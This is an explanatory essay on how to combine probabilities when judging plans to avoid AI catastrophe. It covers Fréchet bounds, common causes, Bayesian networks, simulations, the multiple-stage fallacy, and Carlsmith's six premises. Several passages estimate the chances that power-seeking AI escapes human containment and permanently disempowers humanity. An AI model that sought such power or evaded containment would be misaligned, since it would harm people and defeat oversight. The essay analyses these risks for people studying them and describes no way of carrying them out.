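The rules also affect who is willing to make the effort. Under best shot, people are tempted to free ride on whoever seems most likely to succeed. Under weakest link they have less reason to, because anyone who slacks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions. By this logic, companies may be tempted to leave publishable safety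 research to one another, while restraint might be easier to get than it looks.

Under weakest link, however, everyone may settle on the same very low level of effort. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes two countries that each think the risk of extinction is 50% if they build superintelligence first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks better to each country if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Evidence that one side is really slowing down could therefore change what the other side wants to do. Carlsmith acknowledges that this evidence would not sway a government that thinks the risk is imaginary.

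### Working as if the rest will go well

When a plan succeeds only if all its conditions are met, work on one condition changes the outcome only in futures where the others are met. An alignment researcher who expects governments to fail might still plan for futures in which they succeed, because the research would make no difference if they failed.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish expects that any workable plan will need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to choose one of them and start work even if the others will probably not come together in time. The title's advice comes from the card game Magic, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come.

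Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay of April 2022. Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, thinks humanity will almost certainly not survive advanced AI, and warns against escaping that conclusion by assuming something convenient. People who do this once tend to repeat it whenever they meet an unwelcome fact, usually without keeping count. A plan that rests on five such assumptions, each with an independent 0.3 chance of being true, applies in only about 0.2% of futures. Yudkowsky thinks if the world survives, it will probably be through luck that nobody planned on, and that people who have kept an accurate picture of their situation will be best placed to use it.

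Ladish accepts the warning, and distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. The distinction is sound, but even a necessary condition can be a poor bet. Suppose the other conditions together have a 0.2 chance of holding. Project X adds 0.10 to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if they hold and nothing otherwise, so it adds 0.02 on average. Project Y is a backup that adds 0.03 whether they hold or not, so Y is better. X is better only if the other conditions have more than a 0.3 chance of holding. If both projects needed the other conditions, the 0.2 would reduce their value by the same proportion, and a researcher choosing between them could ignore it.

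The estimate should also use the chance that the other conditions hold in the futures where the work matters, which may be lower than their overall chance. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible future if it survived. A badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. Someone who learns that their work prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that the world is badly run, and should lower their estimate of how good the future will be from 10% to 1.9%. Similarly, a last-minute alignment technique might be most needed where companies had been careless, and careless companies might not use it. Forethought notes that the other conditions can sometimes be more likely to hold in the futures where the work matters, so the chance should be checked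 in each case rather than automatically lowered.

Assuming that other parts of a plan will go well is most dangerous when the work does harm if they don't. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead of its rivals spends its advantage on slowing down for safety. A company might race to gain such a lead, on the assumption that it will be willing to slow down later. Suppose racing adds 0.10 to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the company does slow down, and subtracts 0.05 if it doesn't. If the company is equally likely to slow down or not, racing raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.025. If the company has only a 0.2 chance of slowing down, racing lowers the overall chance by 0.02.

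Ladish's advice therefore suits a researcher whose options all depend on the same necessary condition and do no harm if it fails. Yudkowsky's warning applies more strongly when there is a usable backup, a risk of harm, or a second convenient assumption. It also applies more to a whole field than to one person. A single researcher can reasonably bet that alignment will be fairly easy, but if everyone does, nobody will have prepared for it being hard. Carlsmith complains that many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard, which is one reason for a field to spread its effort over several branches.

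## How is the joint chance worked out when the conditions are linked?

The conditions of an AI plan are seldom independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities usually gives the wrong joint probability. An estimator who knows nothing about how the conditions are linked can still use those separate probabilities to work out the highest and lowest possible joint probability. Anything the estimator does know about the links narrows that range.

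### Limits that hold whatever the links

Suppose a plan needs five conditions to hold, each with a 0.8 chance. Out of a thousand possible futures, each condition fails in 200. If all five fail in the same 200, the plan succeeds in the other 800. If no two fail together, the five sets of 200 failures fill all thousand futures and the plan never succeeds. The joint probability is therefore between 0 and 0.8. If the conditions were independent, it would be about 0.33.

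These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. For n conditions with probabilities p1 to pn:

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest p

The joint chance can be no higher than the chance of the least likely condition, because the plan succeeds only if every condition is met. It can be no lower than 1 minus the sum of the conditions' chances of failing, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

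For the three-part plan, with each condition at 0.7, the bounds are 0.10 and 0.70, compared with 0.34 under independence. For Dickens's eight conditions at 0.9 each, they are 0.20 and 0.90, compared with 0.43. At an OR point, the chance is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger). Interpretability at 0.7 with AI control at 0.5 as its backup had a 0.85 chance under independence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. At 0.7, the backup would add nothing, because it would work only in futures where interpretability had also matured.

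Ranges this wide are rarely enough to decide whether to adopt a plan, but they can be used to find mistakes. Someone who gives a plan a 0.8 chance of success and one of its necessary conditions a 0.7 chance has contradicted themselves, however the conditions are linked. The bounds also show how likely the conditions must be when nobody understands the links. To guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.5, their chances of failure must total no more than 0.5, so each of five equally likely conditions would need a probability of at least 0.9.

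Knowing only the direction of the links can narrow the range a good deal. If each condition is at least as likely to hold once the earlier ones have held as it is on its own, then every factor in the chain rule is at least as large as it would be under independence, and so is the joint chance. In the five-condition example, this raises the bottom of the range from 0 to 0.33.

### A common cause

Conditions often hold or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the institutions responsible for AI are competent. Each of the five conditions has a 0.95 chance of holding if they are competent and a 0.65 chance if they are not, so each still has an average chance of 0.8. Assume also that the conditions are independent once we know whether the institutions are competent.

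All five conditions hold in 0.77 of the futures with competent institutions (0.95 to the fifth power) and in 0.12 of the others (0.65 to the fifth power). The two kinds of future are equally likely, so the joint probability is the average of these, 0.44. It was 0.33 when the conditions were treated as independent.

The chain rule gives the same answer one condition at a time, because each success is evidence that the institutions are competent:

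| Conditions that have held so far | Chance that institutions are competent | Chance that the next condition holds | Joint probability including the next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The last row works as follows. Competent institutions meet the first four conditions 81.5% of the time, and incompetent ones 17.9% of the time. Competent institutions therefore account for 81.5 / (81.5 + 17.9), or 0.82, of the futures where the first four conditions hold. The chance that the fifth condition also holds in those futures is (0.82 × 0.95) + (0.18 × 0.65), or 0.90.

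In this example, a failure shifts the odds more than a success does. If the first condition fails, the chance that the institutions are competent drops from 0.5 to 0.125, so a planner should lower the estimated chance of each remaining condition from 0.80 to 0.69.

The size of the correction depends on how much competence matters. If competence shifts each condition's probability only between 0.75 and 0.85, the joint probability is 0.34, close to the result of simple multiplication. If it shifts each between 0.6 and 1, the joint probability is 0.54. It is also easy to overcorrect. Someone who imagines the plan going well may assume competent institutions throughout and multiply five figures of 0.95 to get 0.77. This calculation ignores the half of futures in which the institutions are not competent.

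A common cause that raises the chance of success when every condition must hold (an AND point) lowers it when any one condition is enough (an OR point). With five conditions at an OR point, the plan fails only if all five fail. That happens about 3 times in 10,000 if the conditions are independent, and about 26 times in 10,000 with the common cause. Engineers often estimate this kind of overlap with the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed share of each safeguard's failures to a shared cause.

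### Conditions that get in each other's way

Some links between conditions lower the chance that they all hold. Suppose a plan needs two conditions, each with a 0.6 chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. But if they never fail together, the chance that one of them fails is 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8, so the chance that both hold is only 0.2. Once the first has held, the chance of the second falls from 0.6 to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

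Secrecy and mutual verification may conflict. A company that wants to stop spies from stealing its models has reason to let few people near them, while a treaty may require it to admit a rival's inspectors. The conflict is more serious under some treaties than others. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre need to see much less than inspectors who review research, so limits on computing power may be easier to combine with secrecy than limits on research.

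A large lead over rivals may make a treaty less likely. The leader could use its lead to improve safety, but rivals who are far behind may refuse an agreement that would keep them there. Suppose the leader has a 0.6 chance of a large lead, and its rivals would sign with probability 0.4 if it had one and 0.9 if it did not. The overall chance of a signed treaty is then 0.6, but the chance of both a large lead and a signed treaty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A large lead could instead make a treaty more likely, because rivals who expect to lose a race may be keener to call it off. An estimator should therefore ask directly how likely rivals are to sign if the lead is large.

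Trying one measure can also weaken its backup. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model with four ways for humanity to survive, any one of which is enough: AI never becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out aligned, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to a ban and funding for AI research runs out. Somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself. By then the methods for overseeing it are out of date, so the failed ban has made oversight less likely to succeed. This scenario is speculative, but it is a reason to keep funding oversight research during a ban.

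Grossi also shows that an overlap between two measures is easy to miss. If each of the four ways of avoiding doom has a 50% chance of working after the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, so they cannot work if alignment has failed. If half of oversight's 50% depends on such methods, its chance of working falls to 25% and the chance of doom rises to 9.4%. The exact figure depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one, a rule that Grossi admits is controversial. The correction applies only if the original estimate for oversight did not already assume that alignment had failed.

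### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram for keeping track of links like these. Every uncertain thing gets a node, and an arrow runs to it from each thing that its probability directly depends on, which is called its parent. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is then the product of one entry from each table:

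P(X1, X2, …, Xn) = P(X1 given its parents) × P(X2 given its parents) × … × P(Xn given its parents)

In the common-cause example, one node for competent institutions has arrows to five conditions. This network needs 11 probabilities, one for the institutions and two for each condition. Without the network's assumptions, six yes-or-no variables would need 63. The network needs fewer because it assumes that the conditions have no other links once the institutions' competence is known. Meyer raises the objection, in the *Discussion* chapter of a 2025 master's thesis, that real AI risks have more complex correlations. An estimator can add the missing arrows, but each one means more probabilities to estimate, and a condition with five yes-or-no parents needs 32.

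The thesis's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists another use of these networks, distinguishing between observing that a condition holds and making it hold. In the five-condition example, if one condition holds without outside help, that is evidence that institutions are competent, and the other four hold with probability 0.56. If a donor pays for that condition to be met, its being met is not evidence about the institutions, and the other four hold with probability 0.50. Securing one part of a plan therefore doesn't make the rest more likely unless that part causes the others.

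The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps how the questions in debates about AI catastrophe depend on each other. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model, which draws on a literature review and consultation with experts, runs from general beliefs about intelligence, through the ways AI might advance and the effects of safety research, to different ways people could lose control of AI. For example, whether advanced AI will pursue goals of its own affects whether it might try to improve itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities might grow. Users can enter probabilities at each point in the software and see how changing an assumption affects the results.

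Putting numbers on such a map has proved harder than drawing it. The project devoted an article, *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, to getting estimates from experts, and asked readers how to proceed. A later article by project members, *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, put numbers into a working model with about 150 parts. The model is built around the six steps of Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI, which run from somebody building dangerous systems to a permanent catastrophe. Users estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, so their estimates can account for links between the events. But the model cannot represent links between errors in the estimates, as when someone who is too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about them all. The article acknowledges that such links probably exist.

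Planners usually lack both the arrows and the tables. As *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out, experts on emerging technology disagree about what causes what as well as about the probabilities, so two experts may draw different networks. Forecasters can supply some of the missing numbers by estimating the probability of an outcome twice, first assuming that an earlier event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in *Conditional trees* and found that, among questions that would be settled by 2030, those it produced this way were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. This approach helps identify events worth watching, but the probabilities are still judgments.

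### Simulation, and an argument that AI risk is lower than it looks

Estimators are usually unsure of their inputs as well, so a simulation replaces each number with a range. A computer draws a value from each range, works out the joint probability, and repeats this thousands of times to show how the results are spread.

Suppose each probability in the three-part plan could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with every value equally likely. If the three inputs vary independently, about 90% of the simulated joint probabilities fall between 0.2 and 0.5. If they rise and fall together, because the estimator is too pessimistic or too optimistic about all three, about 90% fall between 0.14 and 0.68. Treating linked inputs as independent therefore makes the joint probability look more certain than it is, and it also lowers the average from 0.37 to 0.34.

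The best-known use of simulation on AI risk is Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), published online under the pseudonym Froolow. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps, adapted to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. For each of 5,000 simulated worlds, the computer picked one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the six. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

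Multiplication produces this pattern because one low answer is enough to make the whole product low, whatever the other answers are. But the 1.6% also depends on how Bates averaged the results. Bates converted each of the 5,000 risks to odds, took their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product), and converted that back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6%.

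The ordinary average of the possible joint probabilities gives the chance that a catastrophe happens. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is independently either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The product is 0.01 in a quarter of cases, 0.09 in half and 0.81 in a quarter. The median is 0.09, but the average is 0.25, so anyone betting on the catastrophe or insuring against it should use 25%.

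*A model based approach to AI existential risk* makes the same criticism. It widens the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own inputs, which lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The paper calls the apparent drop in risk "only an illusion". If avoiding catastrophe instead required solving six separate problems, widening the uncertainty would make the world look more dangerous. Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilizations, where the effect is real. That paper estimated the chance that there are none at all, so it matters that many simulated galaxies have almost none, even if a few crowded ones keep the average high.

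Bates makes a better case for looking at the whole spread of results when choosing what to do. Worlds with a 1% risk and a 50% risk call for different policies, and a policy designed for the average may suit neither. This makes it valuable to find out which kind of world we are in, though it does not lower the chance of catastrophe in the meantime.

The other main criticism is that picking each step's answer from a different person assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answer to the next. If an optimist puts every step at 0.2 and a pessimist puts every step at 0.9, the optimist's total is almost zero, the pessimist's is 53%, and their equally weighted average is 27%. Shuffling their answers step by step lowers the average to 3%, because most of the simulated experts mix optimistic and pessimistic answers, which neither real person does. In Bates's survey, keeping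 each person's answers together raised the average from 9.6% to 17.3%.

The arithmetic is the same as for a common cause. For two uncertain inputs x and y:

average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if the inputs tend to be high together and low together, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In the five-condition example, the first two conditions each had a chance of 0.95 or 0.65 depending on the institutions. Their covariance is 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225, which raises their joint probability from 0.64 to the 0.66 in the table.

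A simulation therefore needs a believable range for every input and a measure of how the inputs vary together. Planners usually have neither, so they use the spread of expert opinion instead, and the results can depend heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the overall estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Even more concrete risks require judgment. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which uses cyberattacks as its running example, relies on experts to estimate how much AI adds to each part of the risk.

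### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows which guesses are worth improving. In its simplest form, the estimator changes one input at a time from the lowest plausible value to the highest and records how far the result moves. For the common-cause example, where the joint probability starts at 0.44:

| Input | Range | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that institutions are competent | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
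| How much competence matters, with each condition still at 0.8 overall | no effect, up to 0.6 without competence and 1 with it | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Chance of every condition under incompetent institutions | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Chance of just one condition under incompetent institutions | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.43 to 0.46 |

An estimator with extra time should use it to study the institutions and how strongly the conditions depend on them, because further work on any single condition would hardly change the result. A flat list of five conditions would not have shown this, because it leaves out their common cause. A rough answer is often enough. *Discussion* notes that it may suffice to know whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

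In Bates's analysis, the step that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. Respondents who called themselves experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the others thought it would fail about half the time. This disagreement accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' totals.

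In a sensitivity analysis, the range for each input should reflect how uncertain it is. If an overconfident estimator varies an input only between 0.78 and 0.82, that input will look unimportant even if little is known about it. Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations. At an OR point with two reliable routes, making either route worse does little harm, so both look unimportant even though losing both would make the plan fail. The estimator should therefore also vary inputs together when they could plausibly go wrong together. No sensitivity analysis can show the importance of a condition missing from the model.

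### Giving a range and its assumptions

For the three-part plan, "34%" conceals an assumption that hardly anyone believes. An estimator could instead report the following:

- If interpretability, restraint and coordination each have a 0.7 chance and are independent, the plan has a 0.34 chance of succeeding.
- If they share a cause that is present half the time, and that raises each to 0.9 when present and leaves each at 0.5 when absent, the chance is 0.43.
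- Whatever the links, the chance is between 0.10 and 0.70.
- If each condition's own probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the last range widens to between 0 and 0.80.

This takes longer to read, but a critic can see what to dispute. Someone who thinks secrecy will undermine verification can argue for a figure below 0.34, and someone who expects an accident to bring companies and governments together can argue for a higher one. With a single number, they could only say it looked too high or too low.

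Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for estimating the odds of AI catastrophe, and argues that policymakers need not limit themselves to asking experts for a probability. Grossi doubts that even a range is justified, because nobody knows how many ways of surviving are missing from the list. Adding one unknown way with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25% risk in the four-part model, and adding four such ways would cut it to 0.39%. Plans have the same problem, since they may have necessary conditions that nobody has noticed. This is a good reason to say that any range applies only to the listed conditions, but a weaker reason to give no numbers, since people still have to choose between plans.

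A wide range can be enough to make that choice. If a government would fund a backup whenever its main plan had less than a 0.75 chance of success, it would fund one at any figure from 0.10 to 0.70, so it can decide without working out how the conditions are linked. If it would fund the backup only when the chance was below 0.4, the decision depends on the links, so they are worth studying.

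## Does breaking an outcome into steps make the estimate too low or too high?

It can do either. People who judge a many-part outcome as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps avoids that mistake, but many people give each step a cautious probability, which makes the product too low. Listing many separate ways for something to happen can instead make it look too likely.

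### Judging the whole at once

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event, such as drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, and a gamble on a series, such as drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the series, although its chance of success was only 0.48 (0.9 to the seventh power). When the series required only one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, most preferred the single draw from the half-red bag, although the series had the better chance, 0.52. In both cases their judgment of the series stayed too close to the odds of one of its draws, so they overrated the outcome that needed every draw to succeed and underrated the one that needed only one success.

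In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a starker error. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

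Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, about 0.5% compared with 0.1%, because the invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations. A detailed scenario about AI can mislead in the same way, whether it ends well or badly.

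Some critics suspected that people misunderstood the researchers' question. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes a version in which students chose which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on. The error became less common, but 56% of the 60 students still made it. In later experiments, with wording that left no doubt about the meaning of "and", the error was as frequent with bets as without them. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied the kind of event, the links between events and how people answered. The results suggested that people use several strategies to judge conjunctions, so no single correction is likely to suit everyone.

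Splitting an outcome into alternatives also affects people's estimates. According to support theory, developed by Tversky and Derek Koehler in the 1990s, people judge an event's probability from its description, and a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one experiment, people put the chance that a random American death had a natural cause at 58%. Other people gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so the detail made the estimate more accurate here, but it would also have raised an estimate that was already too high.

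Some people judge a category to be more probable than a larger one that contains it. *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993) found this by giving people short case descriptions and having them rank seven categories by probability, including pairs such as Brazil and South America.

These experiments are a good reason to multiply the probabilities of a plan's steps instead of judging the plan as a whole. But people have to choose those probabilities, and they may choose badly.

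### Six stages to a nomination

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that breaking an outcome into steps usually makes the estimate too low, because people multiply many cautious numbers. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2%.

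By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 74%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky blames estimates like Silver's on adjusting each stage's odds too little for success in earlier stages, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and avoiding extreme probabilities.

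Under the chain rule, the figure for the fifth stage has to be Trump's chance in futures where Trump has already won four times. Forecasters may know this and still fall short, because it is hard to imagine how much four surprises in a row would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that Trump is a weak candidate with a 0.5 chance at every stage, and 10% sure that Trump is a strong one with a 0.9 chance at every stage. Trump's strength is then a common cause of success at every stage. Multiplying six average chances of 0.54 gives 2.5%, but allowing for the common cause gives:

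(0.9 × 0.5^6) + (0.1 × 0.9^6) = 0.067

So the chance of the nomination is 6.7%, and about four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the forecaster's main view of Trump was wrong from the start. If Trump passes the first four stages, the chance that he is a strong candidate rises from 10% to 54%, and his chance of passing both remaining stages is 55%.

Overlooking other routes means treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky does not think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so the sixth stage never had to happen. If a fight had a 40% chance of breaking out and Trump had a 50% chance of winning it, his chance of getting past that stage was 80%.

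People also avoid extreme probabilities. Yudkowsky calculates that the market's 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates, then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Both would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can give a ten-step outcome at most an 11% chance, even if each step really has a 95% chance and the true figure is 60%. Someone who wants a low estimate can also get one by adding more steps.

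Cautiously moving each estimate towards 0.5 lowers the total only when most steps are likely. If one step is very unlikely, it can raise the total. Suppose three steps have true chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02, which multiply to 1.6%. A forecaster who moves each number a tenth of the way towards 0.5 will estimate 0.86, 0.86 and 0.068, which multiply to 5%. Breaking down a plan with one nearly impossible condition may therefore make it look more likely to succeed than it is.

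### What Silver thought had gone wrong

Silver himself put less blame on the stages. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver had no formal model behind the early numbers and had turned subjective odds into percentages. The modern nomination system dates only from 1972, so he had little history to build a model from. Even in early January 2016, Silver gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance.

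Silver later suggested a better starting figure of 10–12%. A reader of Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explained the figure. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates who seemed similar to Trump, and all had lost. A standard rule for starting with no information puts the next candidate's chance at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes, which gives 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight. Multiplying six stages at about 0.69 each would have given 11%. Even a short record of similar cases is a useful check on an estimate made by multiplying stages.

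Sam Wang, who runs a rival election forecasting site, was unimpressed by Silver's revised figure, which he thought was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. The polls had favoured Trump for a long time, and Wang's own January estimate, which relied on them, had done well. On Wang's account, Silver would have gone wrong even without breaking the outcome into stages, because he ignored the best evidence when choosing his numbers.

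One famous failure is also weak evidence of how often the method fails. An event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, and critics are more likely to remember the times it does. The first four stages are slightly better evidence, since Silver's numbers gave Trump only a one-in-sixteen chance of passing them all.

### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman most harshly. Kaufman, a programmer, had estimated the odds that cryonics would work by listing about thirty things that could go wrong. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous" and accused Kaufman of not adjusting each probability enough for the earlier steps having gone right, and of overlooking other ways cryonics could work.

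Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that every probability was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, as a footnote had explained. For example, Kaufman had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Kaufman also saw no good alternative route to add, giving less than a 0.1% chance to reviving the body directly because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic.

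Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. Kaufman also conceded that a first version of the estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing, but had corrected this before Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman had hoped that cryonics would work and had decided in advance how likely it had to be to justify signing up, so Kaufman was not looking for a low answer.

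A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a subtler problem. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened, and one plausible explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly every later step easier too. Nobody can look for explanations like this before choosing each of thirty numbers, so a shorter list has a practical advantage.

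Kaufman defends the general practice of splitting a question into steps because it forces people to think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses use the same method to predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, by multiplying together the shares who continue from each page to the next. Kaufman says these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall share directly. However, businesses can measure each share using thousands of visitors, and no comparable data exists for estimating the odds of an AI treaty.

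Good forecasters also use the method. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that used forecasting tournaments to identify unusually accurate people, called "superforecasters", replied to Yudkowsky that its best people multiplied stages all the time. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends breaking down hard questions as the first step. Superforecasters' success is weak evidence for multiplication, since they also do many other things well, and breaking a question down does not have to end in multiplying.

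Direct tests are scarce. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few experiments that compared forecasts built from parts with forecasts of the whole. In two of these, people predicted a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern or the effects of special events separately. That is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired.

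The article suggests an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in less than six hours, some by breaking the outcome into steps and some by estimating it as a whole. One commenter notes that people who split a question up also tend to think about it for longer, so a fair test would have to allow the same time for both methods.

Some evidence supports asking people for conditional probabilities directly. In experiments with brief displays of shapes, people's direct estimates of conditional probabilities were closer to the truth than figures calculated from their other estimates. This result may not carry over to plans for AI, because it is much harder to imagine a world in which China and the United States have signed a treaty than to imagine having seen a certain shape.

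### Too many ways to fail

The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many ways something could happen, give each a small but overly generous chance, and combine them into a large one. Hickman (2024), a professional forecaster, describes making this mistake in *How Not To Predict The Future*. In September 2022, a forecasting platform asked whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman thought of many ways Xi might lose the post, such as death, a coup, retirement or a change of title, and calculated a 72% chance that none of them would happen. The platform's other users gave Xi a 94% chance of keeping the post, which he did.

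Hickman says it was easy to keep inventing ways Xi could leave power, and hard to guess the true odds of very unlikely events. For illustration, ten independent ways at 3.2% each give a 28% chance that at least one happens, while ten at 0.6% each give 6%. Few people can reliably tell a 3% risk from a 0.6% risk, but the forecast depends on which one they choose. Hickman also treated the possibilities as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed.

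People often make this error without calculating anything. Someone may say that AI catastrophe could happen in any of several ways and leave the listener to imagine a high total probability. Someone defending a plan can do the same with a long list of backups. The number of routes matters only if their individual chances are large enough to add up to a substantial total and the routes do not fail together.

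Hickman also broke down the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe in two ways. The estimate was 16.1% with Carlsmith's six steps and 1.7% with a colleague's four, which are that AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause such a catastrophe, and that all three will coincide. Using more steps therefore does not always lower the estimate.

The two sets of answers also contradict each other. In the four-step version, Hickman gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to cause doom. An AI that causes a catastrophe must be able to cause one, so if "doom" and "existential catastrophe" mean the same thing, the chance of a catastrophe can be at most 10%, not 16.1%. Hickman advises trying several breakdowns, averaging them with more weight on the more convincing ones, and then listening to intuition. Before averaging, it helps to find contradictions like this one and decide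 which answer to give up.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) provides the best test of these ideas on AI. Its six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, concern AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands the advantages of power.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith then worked, paid for outside reviews. In one project, Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. They answered alone in 2022, discussed the questions as a group, and updated their answers in May 2023, when some other superforecasters joined them. The last column gives the median answers from the final round.

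| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power wrongly are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
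| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

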